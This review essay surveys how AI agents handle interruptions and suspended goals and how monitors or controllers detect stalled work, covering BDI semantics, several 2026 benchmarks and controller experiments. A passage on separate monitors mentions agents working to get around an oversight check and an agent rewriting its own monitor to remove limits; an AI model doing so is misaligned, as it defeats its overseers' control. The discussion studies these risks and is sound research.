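*An operational semantics for the goal life-cycle in BDI agents* (Harland, Morley and colleagues, 2013) describes how agents with explicit beliefs, goals and plans could suspend and resume goals. A goal starts as Pending, becomes Active when the agent pursues it, and can move to Suspended and back. A fourth state, Monitoring, applies only to goals of keeping a condition true, such as a battery staying charged. In a fifth state, Aborting, the agent cleans up before dropping a goal. In the paper's main example, a Mars rover spots an interesting rock and may suspend its current experiment to investigate.

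The agent stores each goal with its current state, its plan and a set of rules. Each rule is a pair ⟨c, A⟩, where the agent applies operation A to the goal if its beliefs imply condition c. For the repair, one rule would be ⟨the collector works, drop⟩. If somebody else fixed the collector while the goal was suspended, the agent would drop the goal rather than resume it.

A suspended goal also has a "reconsideration condition", which Harland and colleagues describe as a note from the agent to itself. When the condition becomes true, the agent can leave the goal suspended, return it to Pending, reactivate it or abort it.

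The later *Aborting, suspending, and resuming goals and plans in BDI agents*, by Harland, Morley and colleagues (2015), gives the steps in more detail. An agent that suspends a goal first pauses all the plans and subgoals beneath it, then does any necessary clean-up from the top down. For example, a software assistant helping an employee called Alice to submit a research paper might have asked her manager to clear it for publication. If Alice puts the paper on hold, the assistant cancels that request and sends a new one when she resumes.

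When an agent resumes a suspended goal, it normally checks whether the conditions its old plan depends on still hold. If they don't, it aborts the plan but can look for another way to reach the same goal.

A language-model agent rarely has such a life cycle built in, but other things can play the same parts.

| Part of the life cycle | What can play it in a language-model agent | How it can fail |
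|---|---|---|
| Stored goal and its state | An entry in a plan file, or earlier text in the context window | The scaffold shortens the text and loses the entry |
| Saved state of the plan | Files on disk and a log of attempted fixes | The log omits why a fix failed |
| Reconsideration condition | A timer in the scaffold, or a line in the plan file | The model never rereads the line |
| Decision on returning | A new call to the model | The model carries on without asking whether the goal still matters |
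| Check of the plan's conditions | A tool call that rereads files or reruns a test | The model relies on results from before the break |
| Clean-up | Commands that stop or restart test jobs | Old jobs keep running |

The reconsideration condition is probably the hardest part to reproduce in a language-model agent. In Harland and colleagues' design, the program that runs the agent keeps testing the rules. For a language model, a line such as "return at minute 35" has no effect until the model reads it, so the agent has to keep rereading its plan or the scaffold has to prompt it.

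### Three errors after an interruption

Suppose that during the repair the user writes, "The report should cover France, not Germany. But first send me a summary of the background section."

An agent that ignores the interruption keeps repairing the collector. One that acts on outdated assumptions sends the summary and agrees to cover France, but later collects German prices because it never changed the collector's settings. An agent that fails to return sends the summary and stops, leaving the collector broken. In each case the user doesn't get the right report, so an experimenter who scored only the final result couldn't tell which error the agent had made.

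Three benchmarks published in 2026 test how agents handle interruptions. They provide good evidence about outdated assumptions, some about ignored interruptions, and very little about failing to return to the suspended goal.

### When users change a task

In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) built InterruptBench from 165 existing web tasks on a discussion forum, a coding platform, a map site, an online shop and a shop's management system. A language model split each task into an initial request and a later message in three ways. The later message supplies a missing detail (addition), corrects a mistake (revision) or withdraws an unnecessary requirement (retraction). The request and message together always mean the same as the original task, so the original answers still apply.

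The experimenters first let an agent attempt the initial request without interruption. They then replayed the first 60% of its actions, inserted the message and let it continue from there. They measured the share of tasks it completed within k further actions:

SR(k) = (1/N) × Σ 1[τᵢ ≤ k],

where N is the number of tasks and τᵢ is how many actions the agent needed after the message to complete task i. Success rose quickly over about the first ten actions and then levelled off.

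The table gives final success rates, calculated from Zou and colleagues' task counts. In each cell, the first figure is for agents that never received the message and the second is for agents that did. Both use the final version of the task.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% → 55% | 2% → 54% | 30% → 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% → 44% | 4% → 41% | 26% → 39% |
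| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% → 38% | 5% → 37% | 18% → 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% → 30% | 2% → 26% | 16% → 30% |
| Qwen3 | 8% → 27% | 1% → 26% | 20% → 28% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% → 22% | 2% → 18% | 13% → 19% |

Agents almost never completed a revised task without the message correcting it, so an agent that succeeded had almost certainly used the message. Success after a retraction is weaker evidence that the agent used the message, because agents often succeeded without it.

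The table doesn't show how much an interruption hurts performance. For that, the experimenters would also need to give agents the full request from the start:

cost of interruption = success with the full request at the start − success with the message partway.

Zou and colleagues don't report the first figure. Opus 4.5 may have failed 45% of the addition tasks mainly because they were hard. In a separate test, its success rate rose from 5% with no messages to 42% with three, because each message supplied information it needed. Zou and colleagues interpret a slight fall in DeepSeek's success rate between two messages and three as a sign that later updates can interfere with earlier ones, but the fall was only one task out of 165.

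They also report that smaller models did worse when the message came later. However, Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek have identical figures for every type of site at three of the four interruption points, which looks like a copying error.

An agent can notice a new message from the user and still fail to update the work it has already done. In one map task, the user asked for a comparison of walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University, then added that the trip should start from a place called Randyland. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the route planner and reported times for the wrong trip. In the successful run, it changed the starting point and recalculated the route before answering.

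The interrupting message in InterruptBench changes the agent's current task and doesn't give it another task to finish first, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent returns to a suspended goal.

### When results arrive during the work

An agent can also receive new information from agents it has delegated work to. In *Async-RBench*, Zeng, Ou and colleagues (2026) gave a main agent 200 tasks, parts of which it delegated to subagents. The main agent kept working while the subagents did their parts, and their results arrived one at a time. A controller timed each important result to arrive when it would affect work the main agent had already done, but didn't tell the agent how to respond.

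For each such result, the experimenters had written down what the agent should change, keep, avoid changing and check again. The process score, P, is the average over whichever of these four apply. The outcome score, Q, measures whether the work ended up as it should. Each task has one scored event, so

score = 100 × (P + Q) / 2.

In one run, GPT-5.6 Terra added late requirements to a research proposal and kept its original aims, but never properly checked the revision. It fully met two of the three applicable process requirements and reached the correct outcome, so it scored 100 × (2/3 + 1) / 2, or about 83.

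The 200 tasks cover eight scenarios, with 25 tasks each. Nine agents attempted every task three times.

| Scenario | Example | Average score | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed authority | An invoice's official details arrive after the agent has checked its records | 29.1 | 38.7 |
| Outdated result | An old offer arrives after the agent has saved a newer agreement | 40.2 | 53.4 |
| Conflicting results | New evidence arrives after the agent has ranked the causes of a fault | 31.2 | 41.5 |
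| Duplicate result | A message about finished work arrives a second time | 8.6 | 18.5 |
| Partial result | Parts of a merged table arrive before the full version | 21.3 | 31.2 |
| Subagent failure | A delivery agent turns down its share of the orders | 12.2 | 35.8 |
| Change of scope | An audio file meant for several slides arrives after the agent has planned for one | 57.5 | 69.4 |
| Late subagent | A key diagnosis is late and fewer subagents can run | 60.7 | 85.9 |

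Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest overall score, 45.1, and Gemini 3 Flash the lowest, 19.2.

Zeng and colleagues had three of the models continue without seeing a result, to find out what an agent would score by ignoring it. The models scored between 3.7 and 16.1 without the result and between 19.2 and 39.7 with it. A program written to give the right response scored at least 96.4. The models were therefore using the results, but far less well than they could have.

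When a duplicate message arrives, the agent should ignore it and leave its finished work alone. Scores in this scenario were very low, which may be because agents redid work unnecessarily, but an agent also scored zero if it ended its run before the result arrived. Zeng and colleagues caution that the scenarios also use different tasks, so the gaps between their scores don't show which kind of response is hardest.

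The benchmark includes a comparison closer to the one InterruptBench lacks. In a second set of runs, the main agent received all the results together once the subagents had finished. Average task success was 29.7% in these runs, compared with 26.0% when results arrived separately. All nine agents did worse with separate results, by 1 to 6 percentage points. The subagents' work also varied between the two sets of runs, so the timing of the results may not explain the whole gap.

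Some runs that failed only with separate results suggest what can go wrong. In a scheduling task, Qwen3.5 27B gave its final answer while one set of plans was still in a subagent's workspace. This ended the run and cancelled the subagent, so the plans never arrived. The failure resembles not returning to a suspended goal, because the agent left delegated work unfinished. In another task, two agents that had to recover records from an encrypted log began before any report had arrived and built the records from assumptions instead of decoding the log.

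Zeng and colleagues told three agents to rethink their plans after every result. The agents' scores rose by only 2.6 to 3.5 points, and they made 7.5 to 10.2% more calls to the model. The gain may have been small because reconsidering more often doesn't help much if an agent can't tell which parts of its work a result affects. But Zeng and colleagues don't report whether the agents rebuilt their plans, so it's also possible that the agents didn't follow the instruction.

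### When an agent has to return to its first task

The third benchmark explicitly includes a return. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption*, tested systems that navigate simulated 3D scenes. A system has to visit a series of targets, such as a refrigerator and then a book. Partway through, it receives a more urgent series. It finishes its current target, completes the urgent series and returns to the next target in the original one. If X is the original series of n targets and Y interrupts it after target k, the full sequence is

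X[1…k] → Y → X[k+1…n].

Some episodes contain two separate interruptions. In others, a third series interrupts the second, so the system has to finish the second before going back to the first. The benchmark draws on three older navigation benchmarks and has 80,417 episodes, including 6,194 for testing. A system succeeds on a target if it stops within 25 centimetres of a suitable viewpoint. Liu and colleagues measured success on all targets, on the first target after an interruption and on the first target after returning.

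They compared four existing systems with their own, PIFR-Rank, which they trained with extra weight on decisions made just after a return. These are the results for PIFR-Rank and the strongest existing system, MTU3D, with single interruptions and familiar kinds of target.

| Source of episodes | System | All targets | First after interruption | First after return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SG3D | MTU3D | 22.6% | 22.0% | 23.0% |
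| SG3D | PIFR-Rank | 26.7% | 22.5% | 31.4% |
| HM3D-OVON | MTU3D | 49.6% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| HM3D-OVON | PIFR-Rank | 51.7% | 49.0% | 49.0% |
| GOAT-Bench | MTU3D | 52.8% | 47.4% | 61.1% |
| GOAT-Bench | PIFR-Rank | 50.0% | 44.9% | 58.2% |

In five of the six rows, success just after returning was higher than success overall, so returning doesn't seem to have been especially difficult. The benchmark repeated the instruction for the next target when it was time to return, so the systems didn't have to remember that a task was waiting or decide when to go back to it. Interruptions also took effect only between targets, so the systems never had to pick up a half-finished one. They mainly had to find the next target from a new position.

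Results were mixed for more complicated interruptions, in which PIFR-Rank had to return twice. Its success rate was lower on the second return than on the first in SG3D (17.5% against 32.5%) but higher in GOAT-Bench (66% against 44%). The targets differ between returns, so some may be easier to find. Testing the same targets without an interruption would show how much of the difference comes from the interruption.

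The experimenters could also stop repeating the instruction, so that a system would have to determine from its own record that the book came next. That would directly test whether it fails to return. But these systems specialise in navigation, so the results might still not apply to a language-model agent repairing a program.

### Imposed and self-chosen interruptions

In all three benchmarks, the interruption comes from outside the agent. The agent receives a message that something has happened, often with instructions for dealing with it. An agent that interrupts itself has to realise that stopping would help, pick the moment, choose what to do instead and decide when to return.

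Harland and colleagues point out that a decision to suspend a goal can come from the agent's own deliberation or from outside, as when Alice puts her paper on hold. In their design, the agent follows the same steps either way. They deliberately leave out how the agent reaches the decision.

An agent that handles an imposed interruption well has therefore shown some of the skills it would need after interrupting itself, such as updating its work and resuming an old plan, but not the ability to decide when to interrupt itself. It could follow every message perfectly and still spend the whole hour on a hopeless repair if it received no message to stop. The research system that waited five hours for jobs that might have crashed in the first few seconds had this problem, since nothing prompted it to check.

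Failing to resume work after an imposed break is somewhat more informative than succeeding, because the agent may well have the same trouble after a break it chose. But an agent that chooses when to stop can finish a step and write notes first, whereas a message may arrive in the middle of an edit. Some agents could therefore cope better with their own interruptions than with those imposed by others.

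The late-subagent scenario in Async-RBench comes closest to a self-chosen interruption, because the main agent must decide whether to wait for a result or cancel the work. The average score was 60.7, the highest of the eight scenarios. However, the experimenters created the shortage that forces this decision, and the score also covers other behavior, such as keeping finished work.

An experimenter could test self-chosen interruptions by giving an agent both the repair and the background section and sending it no further messages. In some runs, the repair would include a 15-minute installation during which the agent can't do any other work on the collector. A good agent would start drafting the background section and return to the repair when the installation finished. In other runs, current prices would appear in a folder while the agent was drafting, to test whether it checks that the repair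 still matters, or somebody would change the collector's code, to test whether the agent rereads the code before editing it. The experimenter would have to switch off any timer in the scaffold, because it might otherwise prompt the agent to return to the repair.

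## Monitoring by the agent itself or by a separate controller

If no message arrives and no timer goes off, something else has to detect that the repair has stalled. The model doing the repair can check for this in the same context as the work, a monitor with fixed rules can watch the run, or a second reasoning process can direct the first.

### One stalled repair in three designs

By minute 20 in the repair example, the agent has tried three fixes and seen three different errors. The repair's chance of success has fallen to 0.4, so on the earlier figures the agent should load last month's data unless a quick check could show whether to continue the repair.

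When one model both works and monitors, all three errors are already in its context. It may write "these fixes aren't getting anywhere", estimate its chances and load the old data. Laird, Lebiere and colleagues (2025) defend this kind of design for agents with human-like minds in *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition*. In their proposal, ordinary reasoning and metacognition share one working memory and differ only in what the reasoning is about. In one example, an agent playing Wordle, a game of guessing five-letter words, recalls the word "tripe" and registers that it is uncommon but very familiar. The agent infers that the word was probably a past answer and discards it. It needs a signal about the state of its own memory to do this, but no separate module.

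However, this design doesn't force the model to assess its progress. Its context is also full of repair attempts, and the trading experiments suggest that models tend to copy their earlier behaviour.

A rule-based monitor checks the run against fixed triggers. *Agentic Metacognition* (Xu, 2025) describes one that hands the task to a person when the agent repeats an action too often, takes too long or faces too complex a task. The monitor includes a summary of what the agent was trying to do. In the stalled repair, a rule against making the same tool call three times wouldn't fire, because all three fixes were different. A 15-minute limit would fire, but it would also stop a repair that was one minute from working.

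Xu's test of a prototype is weak evidence that such monitors help. The agent succeeded in 388 of 512 runs (76%) without the monitor and 432 of 517 (84%) with it, about 40 more than expected at the lower rate. But the monitor handed over only three tasks, one of which succeeded, so the handovers can't explain the gain. Runs also averaged 10 microseconds without the monitor and 123 with it, far too short for a call to a language model.

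A second reasoning process can judge the repair without having worked on it. Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, built a controller that directs "workers", which are either single model calls or coding agents. It repeats a cycle of four stages:

1. Assess: update a short written account of the run so far.
2. Propose: list possible next steps, without seeing the remaining budget, so that expensive ideas stay on the list.
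3. Evaluate: choose one of them in light of the remaining budget.
4. Dispatch: write the worker's instructions and choose which earlier results it sees, or stop and submit an answer.

In the example, the controller would record that three fixes had failed with different errors. It might propose a fourth fix, a quick test of whether the missing library is available, and a switch to last month's data. If it chose the test, it could give a new worker the crash log but leave out the failed fixes, so that the worker had no pattern to copy. This deliberation uses model calls that the agent could have used for the report.

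### From a trace to a change of course

MIDCA, the architecture with separate cognitive and metacognitive cycles, has an explicit procedure for getting from monitoring to control. It starts by recording a trace of its own reasoning,

τ = ⟨s₀, α₁, s₁, α₂, …, αₙ, sₙ⟩,

where each s is a mental state and each α is a mental action, such as planning or explaining. A mental state includes the current goal, the pending goals, the plan, the agent's model of the world, and any discrepancies and explanations it has found. After every phase of ordinary reasoning, MIDCA runs a full metacognitive cycle on the trace. It checks whether each mental action led to the state it should have. If one didn't, MIDCA diagnoses the failure by searching a library of patterns that link failures of reasoning to their causes. It then forms a goal about its own thinking, which may be to switch to another method of reasoning,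 to change its goals or to learn something.

In the gardening example, the agent couldn't explain why a native plant had died after it sprayed a neighbouring weed. It retrieves a pattern that attributes the missing explanation to incomplete knowledge of spraying, since the agent had just sprayed and no other gardener was nearby. The agent then sets a goal of learning about spraying and runs a learning algorithm on its failed plans. The algorithm might find that spraying one cell also kills whatever grows in the cell to the north, and the agent would then add this effect to its description of the action.

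Cox and colleagues tested the full cycle on random gardens with 1 to 20 goals, 100 gardens for each number of goals. The learning agent achieved more of its goals than an agent that carried out its plans without learning. Its advantage was smaller in gardens where fewer native plants stood next to invasive ones, because it had fewer mistakes to learn from. The experiment can't separate the benefit of metacognition from the benefit of learning, because the other agent did neither. Cox and colleagues are reluctant to compare learning with and without metacognition, since they regard deliberate learning as metacognitive.

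MIDCA's other two responses are more relevant to the collector. If the agent failed to produce a plan for the repair, it could look for a similar repair in memory instead of planning from scratch, or swap the goal for an easier one that serves the same end, such as "the latest prices on the disk". But MIDCA might not detect that the repair had stalled. The agent had a plan for each of its three fixes, so an expectation that planning produces a plan would have held every time. MIDCA would also need an expectation about progress, for example that the third fix should leave fewer errors than the first.

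The trace matters because MIDCA's diagnosis can change what the agent does next. In *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, Fan and Lan (2026) apply this test to newer systems. In their view, a log, an evaluator or a safety filter provides only the raw material for metacognition until its diagnosis can select a different reasoning process during the run. For example, if the scaffold writes "third fix failed" to a file that nothing reads, the agent continues the repair as before.

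Fan and Lan reviewed ten older architectures, eight general frameworks for building agents and 42 recent systems, with a cut-off of 26 July 2026. They found none in which a diagnosis made during a run could replace the agent's planner, its policy for using tools or its rule for stopping. Some systems redesigned their own methods in response to results, but only between runs. Others used their uncertainty to decide when to ask for help or stop, which applies a stopping rule without replacing it. The ratings are provisional and come from a single coder, and Fan and Lan do not claim that the review is complete. The review also predates Dahal and colleagues' controller, which comes close to meeting the criterion because it can drop an approach during a run, although its own four stages never change.

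### A controller that raised scores

Dahal and colleagues tested whether their controller helps by comparing it with "direct control", in which one model call chooses each action after reading the full history of the run. Both versions used the same models, workers and maximum number of calls. The maximum was 1,200 calls per problem on ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild a program from its documentation and from running the original, and 100 on the other three benchmarks, which consist of mathematical proofs, visual puzzles and long chains of reasoning. Each cell gives the score with direct control and then with the controller.

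| Model | Proofs | Visual puzzles | Long reasoning | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% → 91.3% | 77.5% → 84.2% | 53.5% → 62.7% | 46.9% → 48.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3% → 94.6% | 75.8% → 79.2% | 64.7% → 65.1% | 63.7% → 71.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | 78.0% → 80.2% | 77.5% → 80.0% | 65.3% → 66.5% | 65.3% → 67.2% |

The controller did better in all 12 comparisons. However, several of the differences are small, and Dahal and colleagues don't claim that each is statistically significant.

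The two versions had equal budgets, but on ProgramBench with GPT-5.5, direct control stopped after using about 18% of its calls, while the controller used at least 89% with every model. Part of the gain may come from making more calls. On the reasoning benchmarks, the controller's instructions also told it to continue by default and to stop only if it would stake the run on an answer, which may partly explain its extra persistence.

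But more calls alone didn't help direct control much. With Opus 4.8, its score rose only from 62.7% to 65.3% as a larger budget took it from 376 calls to 768. The controller needed a large budget to be worthwhile. At 400 calls, it scored 56.6% with Opus 4.8, well below direct control.

To locate the gain, Dahal and colleagues split success into two parts:

P(submits a correct answer) = P(finds one) × P(submits it, given that it found one).

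The controller mostly improved the first part. With Gemini on the proofs, for example, it raised the share of runs that contained a correct answer by 20 percentage points. It improved the final choice less consistently.

They also tested the monitoring itself by measuring how often a correct answer received a higher rating than a wrong one, where chance is 0.5. For Gemini's proofs, the workers' confidence in their own answers scored 0.55, while the controller's verdicts scored 0.88. This is good evidence that a separate controller can detect faults that a worker misses, although it may also have benefited from comparing several answers. The gap was smaller with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

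On chess problems, the controller did worse than direct control, apparently because further checking overturned correct answers. The controller differed from direct control in its separate stages, its short summary of the run and its access to stored results. Dahal and colleagues didn't test these features separately, so it is unclear which of them produced the gains elsewhere.

### Controllers that raised costs

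In *Good Judgment, Bad Advice*, Vats (2026) tested whether a cheap controller could save money. The agent, Claude Sonnet 5.5, worked on computer tasks through a command line. The scaffold called the controller after two failed commands in a row, after a repeated command or output, after every tenth step, and whenever the agent tried to finish. During the work, the controller could choose to continue, investigate, recover or abandon. When the agent tried to finish, the controller could accept or ask it to verify its work. Choosing to investigate, recover or verify only added a fixed piece of advice to the agent's context, while abandoning ended the run as a failure.

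One controller was a set of rules, and another was Claude Haiku 5.5, a small language model. A third was Jev, a "decision model" that picks from a list of options and gives a probability for each. A placebo intervened at the same moments but chose at random, using the frequencies of Jev's choices in earlier runs. Each version attempted 21 tasks three times.

| Controller | Tasks passed | Cost per attempt | Cost ratio to no controller | Requests to verify per attempt |
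|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | $0.177 | 1 | None |
| Fixed rules | 73.0% | $0.191 | 1.24 | 0.92 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 76.2% | $0.213 | 1.47 | 1.30 |
| Jev | 73.0% | $0.206 | 1.19 | 0.51 |
| Placebo | 71.4% | $0.156 | 0.98 | 0.33 |

The cost ratios are averages of the ratios for individual tasks, so they differ from the ratios of the average costs. Jev raised costs by 19% without changing the pass rate. Consulting it cost only about $0.00008 per decision, but its advice led to longer runs. The placebo had about the same pass rate without the extra cost, so the interruptions alone can't explain the higher costs.

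In a separate analysis of 53 requests to finish, Jev predicted which runs would pass fairly well, ranking a successful run above an unsuccessful one 78% of the time. But it gave these runs an average 50% chance of being complete, which was much too low, since 87% of them passed. As a result, it requested verification for 29 runs, 23 of which were already going to pass. At most six of its requests could have turned a failure into a success.

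No controller abandoned a task in any run, even though abandoning was the one option meant to save money. Without a controller, 10 of the 17 failures ended when the agent hit a time or spending limit. On one task, all 15 attempts across the five versions failed that way. A controller that could recognise a hopeless task might have saved most of the money spent on such attempts, but these controllers mainly checked finished work.

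### Why the results differ

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Vats's estimate of Jev's effect on the pass rate has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, too wide to detect the four-point gain typical of Dahal and colleagues' results. Both experiments also found that controllers increase resource use. Dahal and colleagues count this in the controller's favour because they measure the score within a fixed allowance of calls and unused calls don't raise the score, whereas Vats counts it against the controller because the aim was to reduce cost.

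Jev could add a stock message, such as a request to verify, whereas the other controller could write specific instructions, restart with a clean context and choose between finished answers. The other controller was also the same frontier model as its workers, while Jev and Haiku were small models supervising a stronger one.

Finally, the tasks left different amounts of room for improvement. The agent had already passed 14 of Vats's 21 tasks twice in trial runs, and a typical attempt took only 13 steps. A controller can do little to improve results on short tasks that usually succeed, which is consistent with the poor results that Dahal and colleagues got at small budgets.

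A better comparison would combine elements of both designs. Researchers could run direct control until it had used as many calls as the controller, and add a placebo that picks at random from the controller's proposals. If the controller still performed better than both, its judgement would be the likely cause.

### Training a monitor on the effects of its advice

A controller can predict failure well and still give useless advice, because useful advice depends on whether an intervention would change the result. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a "steering agent" on this. They target a form of goal drift in which a temporary subgoal comes to dominate the whole task. In one example, an agent has to identify an actress from a film and then find out something about her. Its first search gives her name, but it runs three more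 searches about the film. Each of these looks reasonable, but none helps to answer the question.

After every step, the steering agent reads the goal and the run so far. It first makes a single, fast yes-or-no prediction of whether to intervene, and uses the probability of "yes" as a priority score. If the score is high enough, it reasons about the problem more slowly and writes the intervention. For the actress question, it might tell the agent to stop searching for the film and look up the actress.

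To train it, Shen and colleagues took states from the middle of earlier runs, tried several interventions from each state, and compared the results with runs that continued undisturbed. If b is the average result without intervention and Rⱼ is the average result after intervention j, the priority of a state is

q = (1/G) × Σ |Rⱼ − b|,

where G is the number of interventions tried. The fast path learned to rank states by q. Because of the absolute value, q is also high where advice would do damage, so the slow path has to learn separately which advice helps. It did so through reinforcement learning, which rewarded advice that beat both the alternatives and no intervention. The agent receiving the advice never changed.

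Shen and colleagues tested this on seven sets of search questions, scoring answers by how closely their words matched those of the correct answers. Without supervision, a search agent based on Qwen2.5-7B averaged 42.7 out of 100. An untrained steering agent raised this by 1.84 points and the trained one by 6.66, with slightly less than one intervention per question. Planning in advance and verifying the final answer both helped less, even after similar training. Untrained verification lowered the score, and Vats's requests to verify similarly wasted money in most cases.

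The trained steering agent also improved the scores of models it had never supervised, raising Llama-3.1-8B by 15.78 points, Mistral-7B by 12.01 and Phi-4 by 5.92. In a group of five cooperating agents, intervening at every handover lowered the score by 7.14 points with the untrained steering agent but raised it by 5.34 with the trained one.

These gains don't directly measure drift, because the training rewarded any improvement in the answers. The steering agent used a stronger model, Qwen3-8B, than the search agent it supervised, so some of its advice may have supplied better searches rather than corrected drift. This is most plausible for the largest gain, 17.11 points, which came when the steering agent intervened as often as possible. The supervised models are also all small and old by current standards, and a frontier model might not have spent three more searches on the film.

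### Metacognition of its own or a fixed loop

People designed the stages, triggers or training of every monitor described so far. *Position* (Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) argues that an agent which keeps improving itself will outgrow such designs. The paper is about learning over many tasks, where metacognition means knowing one's abilities, planning what and how to learn, and evaluating whether the learning worked. It calls metacognition extrinsic when a fixed mechanism makes these decisions and intrinsic when the agent does.

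They expect fixed mechanisms to fail when the task or the agent changes. For example, a system called STaR improves a model by training it on its own reasoning whenever it reaches the right answer. This requires an answer key, so people would have to redesign the method for tasks without one. Similarly, a rule that stops every repair after 15 minutes might suit an agent that is a weak programmer, but if the agent improves, the rule might cut it off just before it succeeds. If the agent learned how long its successful repairs usually take, it could adjust the limit itself.

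Liu and van der Schaar's best evidence is Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft. Voyager chooses which skill to learn next based on what it can already do, and it outperformed a version that followed an expert's curriculum. But its method of learning each skill was fixed, so Voyager supports only part of their argument. They describe such observations as preliminary and call for systematic comparisons.

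Intrinsic metacognition can take place in a separate context from the work. Liu and van der Schaar classify a system by what makes the decisions, so a separate controller within an agent could be intrinsic if it revises its own methods. A single model that follows a fixed checklist after every step would be monitoring itself extrinsically. The four-stage controller falls in between, because a model makes each decision within a procedure that people wrote.

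### The case for a separate monitor

A monitor with its own context is less likely to copy the worker's habits or accept its confidence, as the ratings of Gemini's proofs suggest. Separation also matters for safety, because an agent that can rewrite its own monitor can remove any limit that interferes with its goal. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked hard to get around a check they believed existed. Liu and van der Schaar warn that an agent left to regulate itself completely could get stuck in unproductive loops or acquire values that people don't share. They suggest that people set the goals and hard limits while the agent manages its learning within them.

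But a separate monitor has access only to what the scaffold passes to it. Vats found that a simple test for whether an agent had verified its work missed agents that did so by running their own programs. A model that monitors itself would at least have those programs in its context. Laird and colleagues add that a system that handles both the task and the monitoring can apply all its knowledge to its own reasoning. Cox and colleagues built MIDCA with a separate metacognitive module but doubt that the separation is strictly necessary. They also point out that under severe time pressure, the drawbacks of any reasoning about reasoning may outweigh its benefits.

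A monitor can itself put a subgoal ahead of the primary goal, the fault it is meant to prevent. In the five-agent system that Shen and colleagues studied, the agent that verified answers sometimes rejected correct ones repeatedly and made the other agents revise them. Its subgoal of approving only answers that were beyond doubt had displaced the goal of answering the question.

For the electricity report, these considerations favour dividing the monitoring between the scaffold and the model. The scaffold can enforce the 60-minute deadline and block the use of a colleague's password, because neither rule depends on how the repair is going. The model may be in the best position to judge whether a fourth fix is worth trying, because it has read all three errors. If its estimates of its own chances prove inaccurate, a second model could judge instead, provided the time saved on hopeless repairs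 is worth more than the extra model calls.

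## What a test must show to count as evidence of metacognition

An agent that abandons a hopeless repair at minute 20 and delivers the report on time has managed its goals well, but this alone is weak evidence of metacognition, because several simpler processes could have produced the same result. Some classifications don't distinguish good goal management from metacognition. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) counts setting, sequencing and adjusting goals as metacognitive control, so any well-timed change of goal would qualify. Its example is a child building a Lego spaceship, who judges their own skill and the time available before deciding whether to plan ahead or build by trial and error. On the strict definition, the judgement of skill is metacognitive and the judgement of time mostly isn't. A test has to show that something like the judgement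 of skill affected what the agent did.

### Four rival explanations

Suppose the agent stops after its third failed fix and loads last month's data. The table lists four explanations for this behavior that don't require the agent to judge its own progress, each with a change to the experiment that would test it.

| Explanation | In the repair example | Control | Result if the explanation is right |
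|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | The prompt includes "give up after three failed fixes" | Delete the line, or change three to six | The agent stops later or not at all |
| Cue in the environment | The third error message contains the word "fatal" | Reword that message, and put "fatal" in the message for an easy fault | The agent stops whenever it reads "fatal" |
| Habit from training | People in the training data often change approach after a few failures | Use an unfamiliar collector that gives a new error each time another part starts working | The agent stops although the repair is nearly done |
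| Decision by the scaffold | A timer ends every repair at minute 20 | Switch off the timer, or keep it and change the model | Without the timer the agent continues, and with it every model stops at minute 20 |

Deleting an instruction may not remove its influence, because other parts of the set-up can suggest the same behaviour. A tool named "abandon goal", for instance, reminds the agent that it can abandon goals. The length of the agent's history can also affect its choices, so the sunk-cost experiment included a neutral history with no dead end.

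Habits are the hardest alternative explanation to exclude, since experimenters rarely know everything in a model's training data. An unfamiliar task makes a ready-made response less likely but doesn't rule it out. Some habits are compatible with metacognition, because a person who has learned to check their progress every ten minutes is still monitoring it at each check. The control therefore only needs to exclude habits that ignore how well the current repair is going.

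The scaffold makes it unclear whether a test measures the model or the whole system. If a separate controller detects that the repair has stalled, the whole system may have metacognition even though the model doing the repair doesn't. Dahal and colleagues isolated the controller's contribution by changing only how the run was directed. To isolate the model's contribution, an experimenter would put different models in the same scaffold.

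An agent that does well under external constraints may know no more about its own abilities than one that fails without them. *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark that tests 16 models' knowledge of their own abilities, includes 597 agentic tasks. It estimates that about 562 of every 1,000 such tasks fail silently when nothing outside the model constrains it. External constraints reduced the benchmark's failure measure by 76% with the models' randomness switched off, and by an average of 70% across five models with some randomness. *MIRROR* concludes that external scaffolding, rather than better self-knowledge, is the way to make agents safer.

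### Ability and how far an agent uses it

Failures need controls too. An agent may drop the repair because it can't program well enough to finish, or because it didn't make full use of the skill it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing an agent's results with the best it could have achieved using its own abilities:

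GD = (E[R | π] − E[R | π₀]) / (max over Π_c of E[R] − E[R | π₀]).

Here R is the score on a task, π is the agent's policy, and π₀ is a policy that chooses actions at random. Π_c contains the policies available to an agent with the same relevant abilities, c. Goal-directedness, GD, is 1 if the agent makes full use of its abilities and 0 if it does no better than chance.

Suppose an agent must build a tall tower from two blocks. Random towers average 15 cm and the agent's towers average 16 cm. If it could have averaged 17 cm by measuring as carefully as it can, its GD is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.5. Another agent might build equally tall towers but be so poor at measuring that 16 cm is the best it can average, in which case its GD would be 1.

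Everitt and colleagues used four tasks with three to five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Build the tallest possible tower of two blocks | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Listing, evaluating and choosing arrangements |
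| Plan and execute | Choose such an arrangement and build it, despite random errors and distractions | The same three, and building a given arrangement |
| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights | All of the above |

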